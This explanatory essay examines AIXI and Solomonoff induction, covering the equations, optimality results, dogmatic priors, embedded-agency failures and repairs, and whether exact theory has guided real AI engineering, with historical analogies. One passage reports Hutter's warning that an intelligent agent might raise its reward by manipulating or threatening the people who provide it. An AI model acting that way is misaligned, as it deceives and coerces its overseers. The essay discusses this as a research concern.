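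On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite data. Some of them go on to do something bizarre, but these usually get less weight because the bizarre behavior takes extra bits to specify.

If a program generates the sequence and the shortest such program is K bits long, a bound in Hutter's paper guarantees that the method makes at most 2K × ln 2 errors, or about 1.4 per bit, however long the sequence runs. For a 100-bit program, that is 139 errors. The choice of machine has a limited effect on this bound. If a 50-bit interpreter translates one machine's language into another's, K can grow by at most 50 and the bound by 69 errors. Leaving aside the computation, Hutter thought it fair to call sequence prediction a solved problem. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the method from four general principles, and AIXI from extended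 versions of them. This is very close to what Dewey meant by a complete axiomatic description.

### Adding actions and rewards

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it sends out an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a number, the reward rₖ. Each hypothesis is now a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. If the agent's lifetime is m cycles, its next action is

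aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all the programs that would print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ if the agent took the actions a₁ to aₘ. The actions and percepts before cycle k have already happened, so any program that conflicts with them is out.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life in that possible future.
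- Each Σ(e) adds up the results for all the percepts the agent might receive in a cycle, each weighted by the programs that predict it.
- Each max(a) picks the best action in a later cycle, given everything the agent will have seen by then.
- argmax(aₖ) returns the action that starts the best plan.

The structure resembles Shannon's tree for chess, with an average over possible percepts where the chess program has the opponent's reply.

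For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and two hypotheses survive, again with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both. The right button always gives 0 under the likelier hypothesis and 1 under the other. With one press remaining, the right button is worth 0.2 on average, so the agent presses left. With ten presses remaining, it should press right once to find out which hypothesis is true. If the likelier one is true, it gets nothing for that press and 0.5 for each of the other nine. Otherwise, it keeps pressing right and gets 1 for each of the ten presses. Its expected total is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, whereas pressing left every time gives 5. AIXI needs no separate rule about when to explore, because each later max already accounts for what the agent will have learned.

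### What Hutter proved

The theory of AIXI assumes that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, that actions and percepts come from finite lists, and that rewards stay within fixed limits. It also requires a finite lifetime or a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. Under these assumptions, AIXI gets the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is optimal in this precise sense, but does not do best in every individual environment.

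No agent could do well in every environment. Hutter described a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to reward 1 forever and action 1 to reward 0 forever, and in the other the actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two.

Acting is also harder than predicting in less extreme cases. Suppose only one of about a million possible actions ever gives a reward, and specifying that action takes about 20 bits. An agent may have to try nearly all of them, whereas the error bound for predicting a sequence of the same complexity is 28. The agent can need far more tries because each failure rules out only one action, while a predictor sees the right answer after every mistake.

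Hutter could not prove a general bound on AIXI's mistakes. He did prove that its predictions about the actions it actually takes converge to the truth, and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He did not prove his main claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, but said he expected it to be true.

The choice of lifetime m can greatly change what the agent does. Hutter imagined an agent that can take k² days of holiday after working k days in a row, so 10 days of work allow 100 days off. Only holidays give reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an endless lifetime, the agent can always get more reward by working longer first, so it never stops working and gets no reward. Hutter thought this probably applied to AIXI too, and he was unsure whether the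 choice of lifetime was a detail or a central problem.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter turned the quantity that AIXI maximises into a measure of intelligence. A policy π is a rule that fixes an agent's action after every possible history. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here ν runs over the computable environments, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If there were only two environments, with K equal to 3 and 5, an agent that scored 0.9 in the simpler one and 0 in the other would get 0.9/8, or about 0.113. An agent that scored 0.5 and 1 would get 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094, so it would count as less intelligent. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

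The measure is meant to capture the ability of an agent, human or machine, to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Joel Veness conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is hard to turn into a practical test, since a computer can only approach the true score in the limit. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the measure's weights and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. But Hutter said in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that his theory seemed to be the first “sound and complete” mathematical theory of rational intelligence.

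### The cost of computing it

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to find every program that fits the history, and some programs run forever without printing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A computer that searches for longer will find more programs that fit, but it can never determine how much weight the remaining ones carry. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as the main difficulty, and notes that some algorithms approach AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing.

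Hutter designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs up to l bits long and lets each of them compute for at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Go through every string of a chosen length P and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
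3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, in estimated reward, as any program that meets the same limits on length and computation time and provably never overestimates its reward. The proof that a program never does so can have length at most P, so the result leaves out programs that act well but have no proof that short.

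Each action takes computing time of the order of 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, about as much as twelve characters of text, there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer running a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking the proofs beforehand takes time of the order of P² × 2^P, which is usually far longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Researchers have run greatly simplified versions of AIXI on simple games, but Hutter expected that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality would be very difficult.

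Like Shannon's chess tree, AIXI could be a useful specification even though no computer can run it. The next two problems are more serious for a designer because they concern what AIXI would do if one could.

### The choice of machine

The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, this choice adds a fixed number of errors, and Hutter expected it to matter little for AIXI too. Twelve years after his paper, Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of machine can determine everything AIXI does. They described their results as entirely negative.

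They started from any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and defined an environment that behaves just like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They gave this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

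An AIXI with this prior never learns that the threat is empty, because while it obeys, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions and no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, it gives the threat a probability of about 99%. The expected reward for breaking the rule is then at most 0.0099, even if the usual mixture would give the maximum reward of 1. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from obeying. Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior. If the rule is a way of predicting bits that gets one in three right, AIXI will keep to it and do worse than random guessing.

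They constructed another prior for agents with a finite lifetime. Its machine in effect scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way and averages the results, so no action makes any difference and every policy is optimal. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

These priors also undermine the measure of intelligence. In a corollary titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine whose weights give it a score close to the maximum.

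Pareto optimality doesn't help specify general intelligence, because every policy is Pareto optimal. No other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. For example, any policy that does better than doing nothing in one environment must act at some point. Another computable environment leads up to that first action, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that stays still and 0 forever to one that moves. The policy does worse than doing nothing there, so doing nothing is still Pareto optimal. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

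No designer would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter regarded such machines as unnatural, but it is difficult to define a natural one. A designer might require that a short program on the proposed machine can imitate some standard machine. The dogmatic machine passes this test, needing only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. Requiring that a short program on the standard machine can imitate the proposed one excludes complicated dogmas but not simple ones, and somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller's earlier attempt to define a natural machine mathematically also failed. These results show that AIXI's optimality theorems are no evidence that it would behave well, though they don't show that it would misbehave on an ordinary programming language.

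AIXI may never explore enough to correct its prior, and Leike and Hutter note that this problem affects Bayesian agents in general. The image classifiers that fell back on their prior for the black corner pixels had a similar problem, though they could not avoid evidence through their own actions. An agent designed to explore more will eventually do well on average, by one definition, whatever machine it uses. But it has to try things that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the definition by entering a trap, because every action is optimal once nothing can improve the reward.

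### An agent outside its world

The equation has places for outgoing actions and incoming percepts, and nothing in the environment can alter the way AIXI chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, calls such agents dualistic. A real machine is an embedded agent. It is smaller than its world and made of the same materials, and the world can break it, change it or copy it.

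Imagine a robot that works in a scrapyard and earns a reward of 1 per cycle, with 100 cycles to go. Its program runs on a chip in its body. An object worth 10 lies beyond a powerful electromagnet. If the robot fetches it, the magnet will corrupt the chip, and the robot will drive in circles and earn nothing more. An AIXI that has never been near the magnet would plan to collect the 10 and then keep choosing well, because its equation takes the maximum over actions at every remaining cycle. It would expect 10 + 99 = 109, compared with 100 for staying away, but it would actually get 10.

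AIXI might still avoid the magnet. Its hypotheses include programs in which commands stop having any effect near the magnet, and if AIXI had watched other robots break down there, those programs might gain enough weight to keep it away. But they would predict the reward correctly for the wrong reason. None of AIXI's hypotheses can express the fact that its choices come from the chip, so it could study the chip's wiring in detail and learn nothing about how it will choose after the damage. AIXI also has to predict the danger correctly before its first accident. Hutter saw this problem with flat batteries. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it can't learn from the experience, so he thought robots would need some built-in instincts.

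AIXI is an extreme case of misspecification. It considers every computable world, but it is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI. The same problem arises when two AIXIs interact, because neither can represent the other exactly.

The reward signal is also part of the world. The equation refers only to the number that arrives on the input channel, not to the task the designers had in mind. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. He regarded this as a problem for any AI more intelligent than people, but thought AIXI would probably not tamper with the signal directly, since this was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. That is a guess about what the equation implies, and a designer would want a proof.

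### Attempts at repair

The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Other researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea in an extremely simple environment, where the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this pattern, because its predictor must model the actions too, and these sequences keep disturbing the weights of its hypotheses.

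They point out that an adversary chose the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found a partial remedy. Solomonoff's weights leave some probability that the sequence stops. If the predictor divides this probability among the possible next symbols, it does learn any environment that involves no chance. They doubt this works for environments with randomness, but the question is open.

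In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more thorough repair, which adds a reflective oracle to AIXI. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. Such questions can produce paradoxes. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then do the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in cases like this, so the program prints each digit half the time and neither answer is wrong. An agent and a world that contains it can then both be programs that consult the oracle, so the agent's hypotheses can include a correct description of that world.

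Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. An algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, which no one has shown for the original AIXI. With Leike and Taylor, they extended the method in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions and predicts them. But the repaired agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. They also say it is unclear how such a theory would treat a self-improving agent, one of the cases MIRI most wanted to understand.

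*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) builds a larger theory from the same parts. Its agents consider descriptions of whole universes, including themselves as well as their surroundings, and predict their own actions along with their percepts.

This changes how an agent behaves towards others like it. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice will defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Both copies reason this way and get 1. An agent that uses one model to predict both itself and its copy will conclude that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too, so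 it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff's weights favour this kind of reasoning, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different ones. They prove that such agents eventually act close to the best response given their own beliefs, if the true universe is among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition while keeping every computable universe among the hypotheses.

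The theory involves a disputed choice about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence about what others will do. Evidential decision theory says it should, but many philosophers hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes. The question did not arise in Hutter's original equation because nothing else in the world could resemble the agent. Once the agent is part of its world, a theorist has to answer it. In Self-AIXI, a small change to one definition turns an evidential reasoner into a causal one.

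Theorists can also gain only so much by modeling more of the agent as part of its environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012, when they modeled the agent as just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Their model seems to cover everything that could happen to a machine, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Did the exactness help?

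AIXI is completely defined and the theorems about it are correct, but it would still drive past the magnet. An exact specification can therefore be wrong about damage and modification, which Soares and Fallenstein considered among the most important cases for safety.

Defenders of formal theory reply that people know about these faults because Hutter wrote down an equation. Hutter had argued that a formal theory is often a great step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute it. The work on bad priors supports him. Pareto optimality, unlike a vague ideal of good reasoning, is precise enough that Leike and Hutter could prove that doing nothing satisfies it, and theorists then knew they needed a different standard. The work on joint AIXI also identified a specific failure and a partial remedy, where before there had been a general belief that the idea was hopeless. *Embedded Agency*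 uses AIXI both as a foil and as inspiration. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how a dualistic agent works, and comparing it with an embedded agent helps them say what confuses them about the embedded one.

This is a good defence of AIXI as a research tool, but it works better for some faults than for others. Leike and Hutter found the dogmatic prior by reasoning from the definitions. Nobody could have found the missing chip that way, because the definitions don't mention one. Someone had to compare the equation with an actual robot. Even the faults that could be derived from the definitions took time to find. Hutter published the theorem on Pareto optimality in 2002, but he and Leike didn't show that it ruled nothing out until 2015. The delay did no harm, since no one could run AIXI in the meantime.

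## Has theory of this kind guided the design of real systems?

Dewey looked for a case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped people predict, explain, fix or design out a fault in a real AI system, and found none. His main examples of such descriptions were AIXI and Solomonoff's method. By 2017, engineers had had 17 years to apply AIXI and about half a century to apply Solomonoff's method. Dewey thought that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced systems, some should already be helping with current ones.

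He suggested two reasons for the gap. First, engineers can only approximate an ideal that no computer can run, and the approximation may need too much computation or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Second, the ideal may use the wrong concepts. A theorist could describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff's method, and that might be true without helping anyone predict when the network will fail.

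A lack of cases is weak evidence if few people have tried, and Dewey allowed for this by saying that serious attempts would be most likely to raise his estimate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. MIRI gave a similar account of DeepMind's founders, who counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. Dewey considered inspiration a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making.

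Soares agreed that AIXI had had limited influence. He thought this was partly because programmers were already penalising complexity and searching trees of possible moves, and combining the two adds little for someone who knows both. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better example of useful theory. None of them wrote down a complete AI system, so their work doesn't meet Dewey's challenge as stated, but it could still show that engineers benefit from exact theory.

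### A program built from AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), which Hutter co-wrote, described the first practical program based directly on AIXI. The program keeps the structure of AIXI's equation but replaces the two parts that no computer can carry out.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaced the set of all possible programs with suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might give a 90% chance of a 1 if the last bit was 1, and look one bit further back if it was 0. The number of trees grows quickly with depth, the maximum number of bits they can look back. There are 26 trees at a depth of three and 458,330 at a depth of five, and several of the tests used a depth of 96. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, computes the Bayesian average over all of the trees exactly, giving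 simpler trees more weight. The computation for each bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

Searching through every future is also impossible. In tic-tac-toe, the program had 9 possible actions and 19,683 possible observations per cycle, and it looked nine cycles ahead. For a player who doesn't know the rules, that makes more than 10⁴⁷ futures. The team instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked well in Go programs. It simulates a few hundred futures, trying promising actions more often, and picks the action with the best average result.

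They tested the program on nine games without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's location that is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two reports that agree gains about 6.7, so the program had to learn to listen more than once.

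The program came close to the best possible score on the eight smaller games and matched or beat two other learning programs. It needed half a million cycles to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and five million for a poker game with three cards. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

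So AIXI has guided the design of a working program, which partly answers Dewey. The details also support Soares's explanation, since both replacement parts came from other fields.

The program also needed a separate rule about when to explore, which AIXI does not. It could look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, often too few to see what an experiment was worth, so the team made it act at random at least 90% of the time at first, and less often as it learned. They also gave an argument, which they called not completely rigorous, that its average reward would approach the best possible in the long run. The argument assumes that no action permanently rules out a later observation, so it doesn't cover the scrapyard magnet, where one bad choice can't be undone.

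Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. Two of them, Joel Veness and David Silver, later worked on the DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. That system used a neural network and Q-learning, a method from 1989 that was not derived from AIXI.

### Networks trained on random programs

A more recent approach uses neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used the same principle as TabPFN, but with random computer programs instead of invented tables. They created a programming language with seven instructions, ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol it printed. Random generation produces short programs more often, so the best possible predictor of this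 data is Solomonoff's weighted average, restricted to programs within those limits.

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the team sampled programs in a different way that produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They used theory to justify this shortcut, proving that under mild conditions it still gives every computable pattern some weight.

Grau-Moya and colleagues could compare the networks with the exact Bayesian answer on sequences generated by suffix trees, because context tree weighting computes it. The largest transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, matched that answer, as did the largest LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. Nobody can compute the ideal answer for the output of random programs, so the team used a loose bound, which all the networks beat. Transformers trained on this output also became slightly more accurate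 at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers failed on sequences four times longer than those in training, and the team said they could not guarantee that the networks are as general as the ideal predictor.

No network could match Solomonoff's method in full. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a finding by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of the method can have any of its optimality properties. One of these properties is that the method makes a limited number of errors on every sequence that a program can generate. No program that predicts sequences of zeros and ones can match this, because a second program can compute each of its predictions and print whichever symbol the first program gave the lower probability. The first program will then be wrong about every symbol in that sequence.

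Over sequences of limited length, an approximation can get close on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor whose average training penalty over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the ideal. They proved that its total squared error in an environment with prior weight w is at most a constant times

log(1/w) + η/w

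The ideal predictor also pays the first term. The second comes from the approximation and can be enormous when w is small.

For example, suppose the ideal predictor assigns a certain opening string a probability of one in a million. A second predictor copies the ideal except after that string, where it gives each of the next 10,000 symbols a 50% chance. This adds at most one bit of penalty per symbol, so the average penalty per sequence rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits, which is too small to notice in training. But in an environment that always begins with that string, the second predictor would do no better than random guessing on the next 10,000 symbols.

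The extra error, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is only of the order of η. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is of the order of log C + Cη. Li and Teng conclude that engineers have a reason to add invented examples of rare but important tasks.

This is close to what Dewey was asking for, because it offers an explanation of a familiar fault in trained systems and suggests a remedy. However, it proves only what a small training penalty permits, and doesn't establish that real networks fail in this way. The main bound holds for any Bayesian average over a list of environments, not just Solomonoff's, so an engineer could use the argument without a complete theory of prediction, much as she uses the derivation of weight decay.

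### MIRI's papers under review

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, MIRI chose five recent papers and results it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

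The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a proof system that can reason about itself. The paper was motivated by software that updates itself. A reviewer considered it technically impressive but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried a single concrete example. Soares agreed. He said the paper was meant to encourage the people who write verification tools to prepare for such software, and that progress on the next stage had been slow. Before the reviews, he had predicted that most reviewers would be lukewarm. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would need much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its progress was real. That makes the reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it also leaves outsiders without an easy way to check whether the progress is real.

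One adviser gave an example of the research he would prefer. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and uses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate is 1 three-quarters of the time and -1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and a separate set to value it, which brings the average back to 0. Researchers later applied this method to deep networks and improved their performance. Here, a little probability theory explained a fault in a real system and led to a fix. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

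He gave a different answer to an adviser who expected advanced systems to rely on heuristics and so avoid the problems of ideal reasoners. He argued that if the heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to look for faults in the ideal, but an approximation can still be faulty when the ideal is sound, as the program based on AIXI shows.

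MIRI's fifth result was an early version of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A highly regarded machine learning researcher later reviewed this work very positively. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years largely because of that review, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. The review was evidence that the research was good, but it didn't show that anyone had used the research to build a system.

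### Chess

Shannon estimated in his 1950 paper that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He proposed instead looking a few moves ahead and scoring the position, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. He based the search on theory but made rough guesses at the scores, which he left for others to improve by trial.

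Because Shannon had defined the result of a search exactly, later programmers could prove that certain shortcuts leave it unchanged. One of these, alpha-beta pruning, skips any line of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best, it reduces the number of final positions the program must score from a million to about two thousand. Deep Blue used this method to search around 200 million positions per second. Its scoring function had about 8,000 features, which its designers spent years adjusting with the help of grandmasters.

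Programmers also found that looking a fixed number of moves ahead caused mistakes. A program about to lose its queen may sacrifice a pawn to delay the loss until after the last move it examines, and then lose both. In 1973 Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect. A few years later, Dana Nau proved that in some artificial games a program that searches deeper makes worse decisions, because its scores for positions are imperfect. Deeper search does help in chess, but programmers learned that from the games their programs played.

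Programmers therefore knew from Shannon's ideal what to approximate, but they had no guarantee that an approximation would play well. The exception is endgames with seven pieces or fewer. Computers have carried out the full backward calculation for these, so programs that look up the answers play perfectly. For all other positions, engineers judge a chess program by its results, and the worst a mistake can do is lose a game.

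### Error-correcting codes

Shannon's theory of communication is a stronger precedent for MIRI, because it is about reliability. Suppose a noisy line flips 11% of bits. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate drops to about 3.4%, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces errors further but takes even longer.

In 1948 Shannon proved that the sender can do much better. For a line that flips each bit independently with probability p, he defined the capacity

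C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.11 the capacity is about 0.5. By encoding long blocks together, the sender can make errors as rare as she likes while sending nearly one bit of message for every two bits transmitted, but no code can do this at a rate above capacity.

The theorem guarantees that good codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one. Shannon's proof used codes chosen at random, and to decode a block of 1,000 bits the receiver might have to compare it with about 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages. Engineers spent decades looking for codes they could decode quickly. Robert Gallager invented a very good family in the early 1960s, but computers were too slow for it and most engineers forgot it for 30 years. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues announced turbo codes, which they had developed largely by experiment and which came within a decibel of Shannon's limit. In 2009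 Erdal Arıkan published the first practical codes proven to reach the limit. 5G phones use both his codes and Gallager's.

The limit was useful throughout this search because engineers could calculate it, so they knew how much more they could improve and when to stop. Nobody can calculate how far a trained network's predictions are from Solomonoff's, so Grau-Moya's team had to use a loose bound.

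Even here, reliability depended on more than the theorem. The formula assumes that each bit flips independently, but a scratch on a compact disc can destroy thousands of neighbouring bits. The disc's designers therefore spread each block of data over a longer stretch of track, so that a scratch does a little damage to many blocks. Some modern codes also have an error floor, a low failure rate that hardly falls further as the line improves. If one bit in a trillion is still wrong, an engineer may have to simulate trillions of bits to notice.

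### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before there was a theory of thermodynamics. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of such engines by varying one part at a time and measuring the result. James Watt found that Newcomen's design wasted most of its steam on reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and he added a separate condenser so the cylinder could stay hot. He worked from measurements and a partial understanding of heat.

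Computing had a similar history. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, a century before Turing published his theory in 1936, and companies were selling calculating machines long before Turing's work. Turing did not start from nothing, but his work greatly helped the people who built electronic computers.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to the work any engine can get from heat, and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates. In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is

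1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the condenser is at 40 °C, a boiler at 100 °C gives a limit of 16% and a boiler at 180 °C gives 31%. An engineer can see from this that polishing the pistons of a low-temperature engine will achieve only so much and that she should look for a way to run it hotter. Carnot derived his result while believing that heat was a fluid that engines do not use up. This was wrong, but his main conclusion survived, so a theory can be useful before its foundations are right.

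In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel designed an engine from Carnot's ideal cycle. His first plan required pressures that no engine of the time could withstand, and he spent years changing it. The engine he demonstrated in 1897 turned about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into work, more than the best steam engines of the day.

This work concerned engine performance, and boilers kept exploding. In 1865, four decades after Carnot's book, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and more than 1,100 people died. Carnot's limit does not help an engineer find a corroded plate or a jammed safety valve. Boilers became safer through better steel, design standards and regular inspection, and engineers learned much of what they needed from accidents. This counts against the idea that an exact theory of how something works will also make it safe. But it gives little support for relying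 on experience with advanced AI if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

### Rockets

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy comes from his 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It takes place in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. A researcher is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that, if there were no air resistance, it would circle the Earth forever. A visitor objects that nobody plans to travel by cannonball and that real rockets have to cope with wind and weather. The researcher replies that if people can't solve even this simple case, they don't understand enough to aim a real rocket. She says that a rocket pointed at where the Moon appears in the sky will miss, even with better weather forecasts.

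The cannonball corresponds to the diamond-making computer the size of Jupiter, and the analogy explains well why someone might study an unrealistic problem. Newton's laws give, in one line, the speed the ball needs to orbit near the ground. It is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the radius of the Earth, or about 7.9 kilometres per second. The real Moon missions depended on the same theory for their course, which trial and error could not realistically have found.

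In the early 1960s, violent pressure waves in the burning fuel tended to destroy the main engine of the Saturn V, the rocket that took people to the Moon. Engineers had no theory good enough to design the problem away, so they set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves, and kept changing the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died out by themselves. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. The astronauts' lives depended on both the exact theory and the tests, and the engineers could accept losing engines on a test stand.

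The main objection to the analogy is that it assumes intelligence resembles physics. The cannonball is informative because the same law of gravity governs the rocket, and because engineers can start with the simple case and then add the effects of air, fuel and the Moon's pull. If general intelligence comes from many different techniques with no common principle, engineers may learn very little about a real machine from the solution for an ideal reasoner. Readers of the dialogue side with the researcher partly because they know Newton found his laws, but nobody yet knows whether intelligence has comparable laws.

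## Is intelligence the kind of thing that has an exact theory?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Scientists find both concepts useful, but only momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram trolley and sticks to it, a physicist can calculate that the pair will move off at 2 metres per second. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness this way. A thick coat helps a fox in a cold winter and harms it in a hot summer, and how much it matters depends on the fox's food, parasites and rivals. Ngo attributed the lack of a formula to the nature of fitness rather than to a gap in biologists' knowledge. Fitness depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings, so a complete formula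 would have to describe all of that.

Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence resembles momentum. He thought people who hold it tend to find these ideas natural:

- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. Ngo didn't count brute-force ideals like AIXI, for the same reason that he didn't count physics as a simple description of biology.
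- There is an ideal decision theory, and advanced AI will very probably be an agent.
- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, are the foundation of the theory of knowledge.
- For any body of evidence there is one objectively right degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
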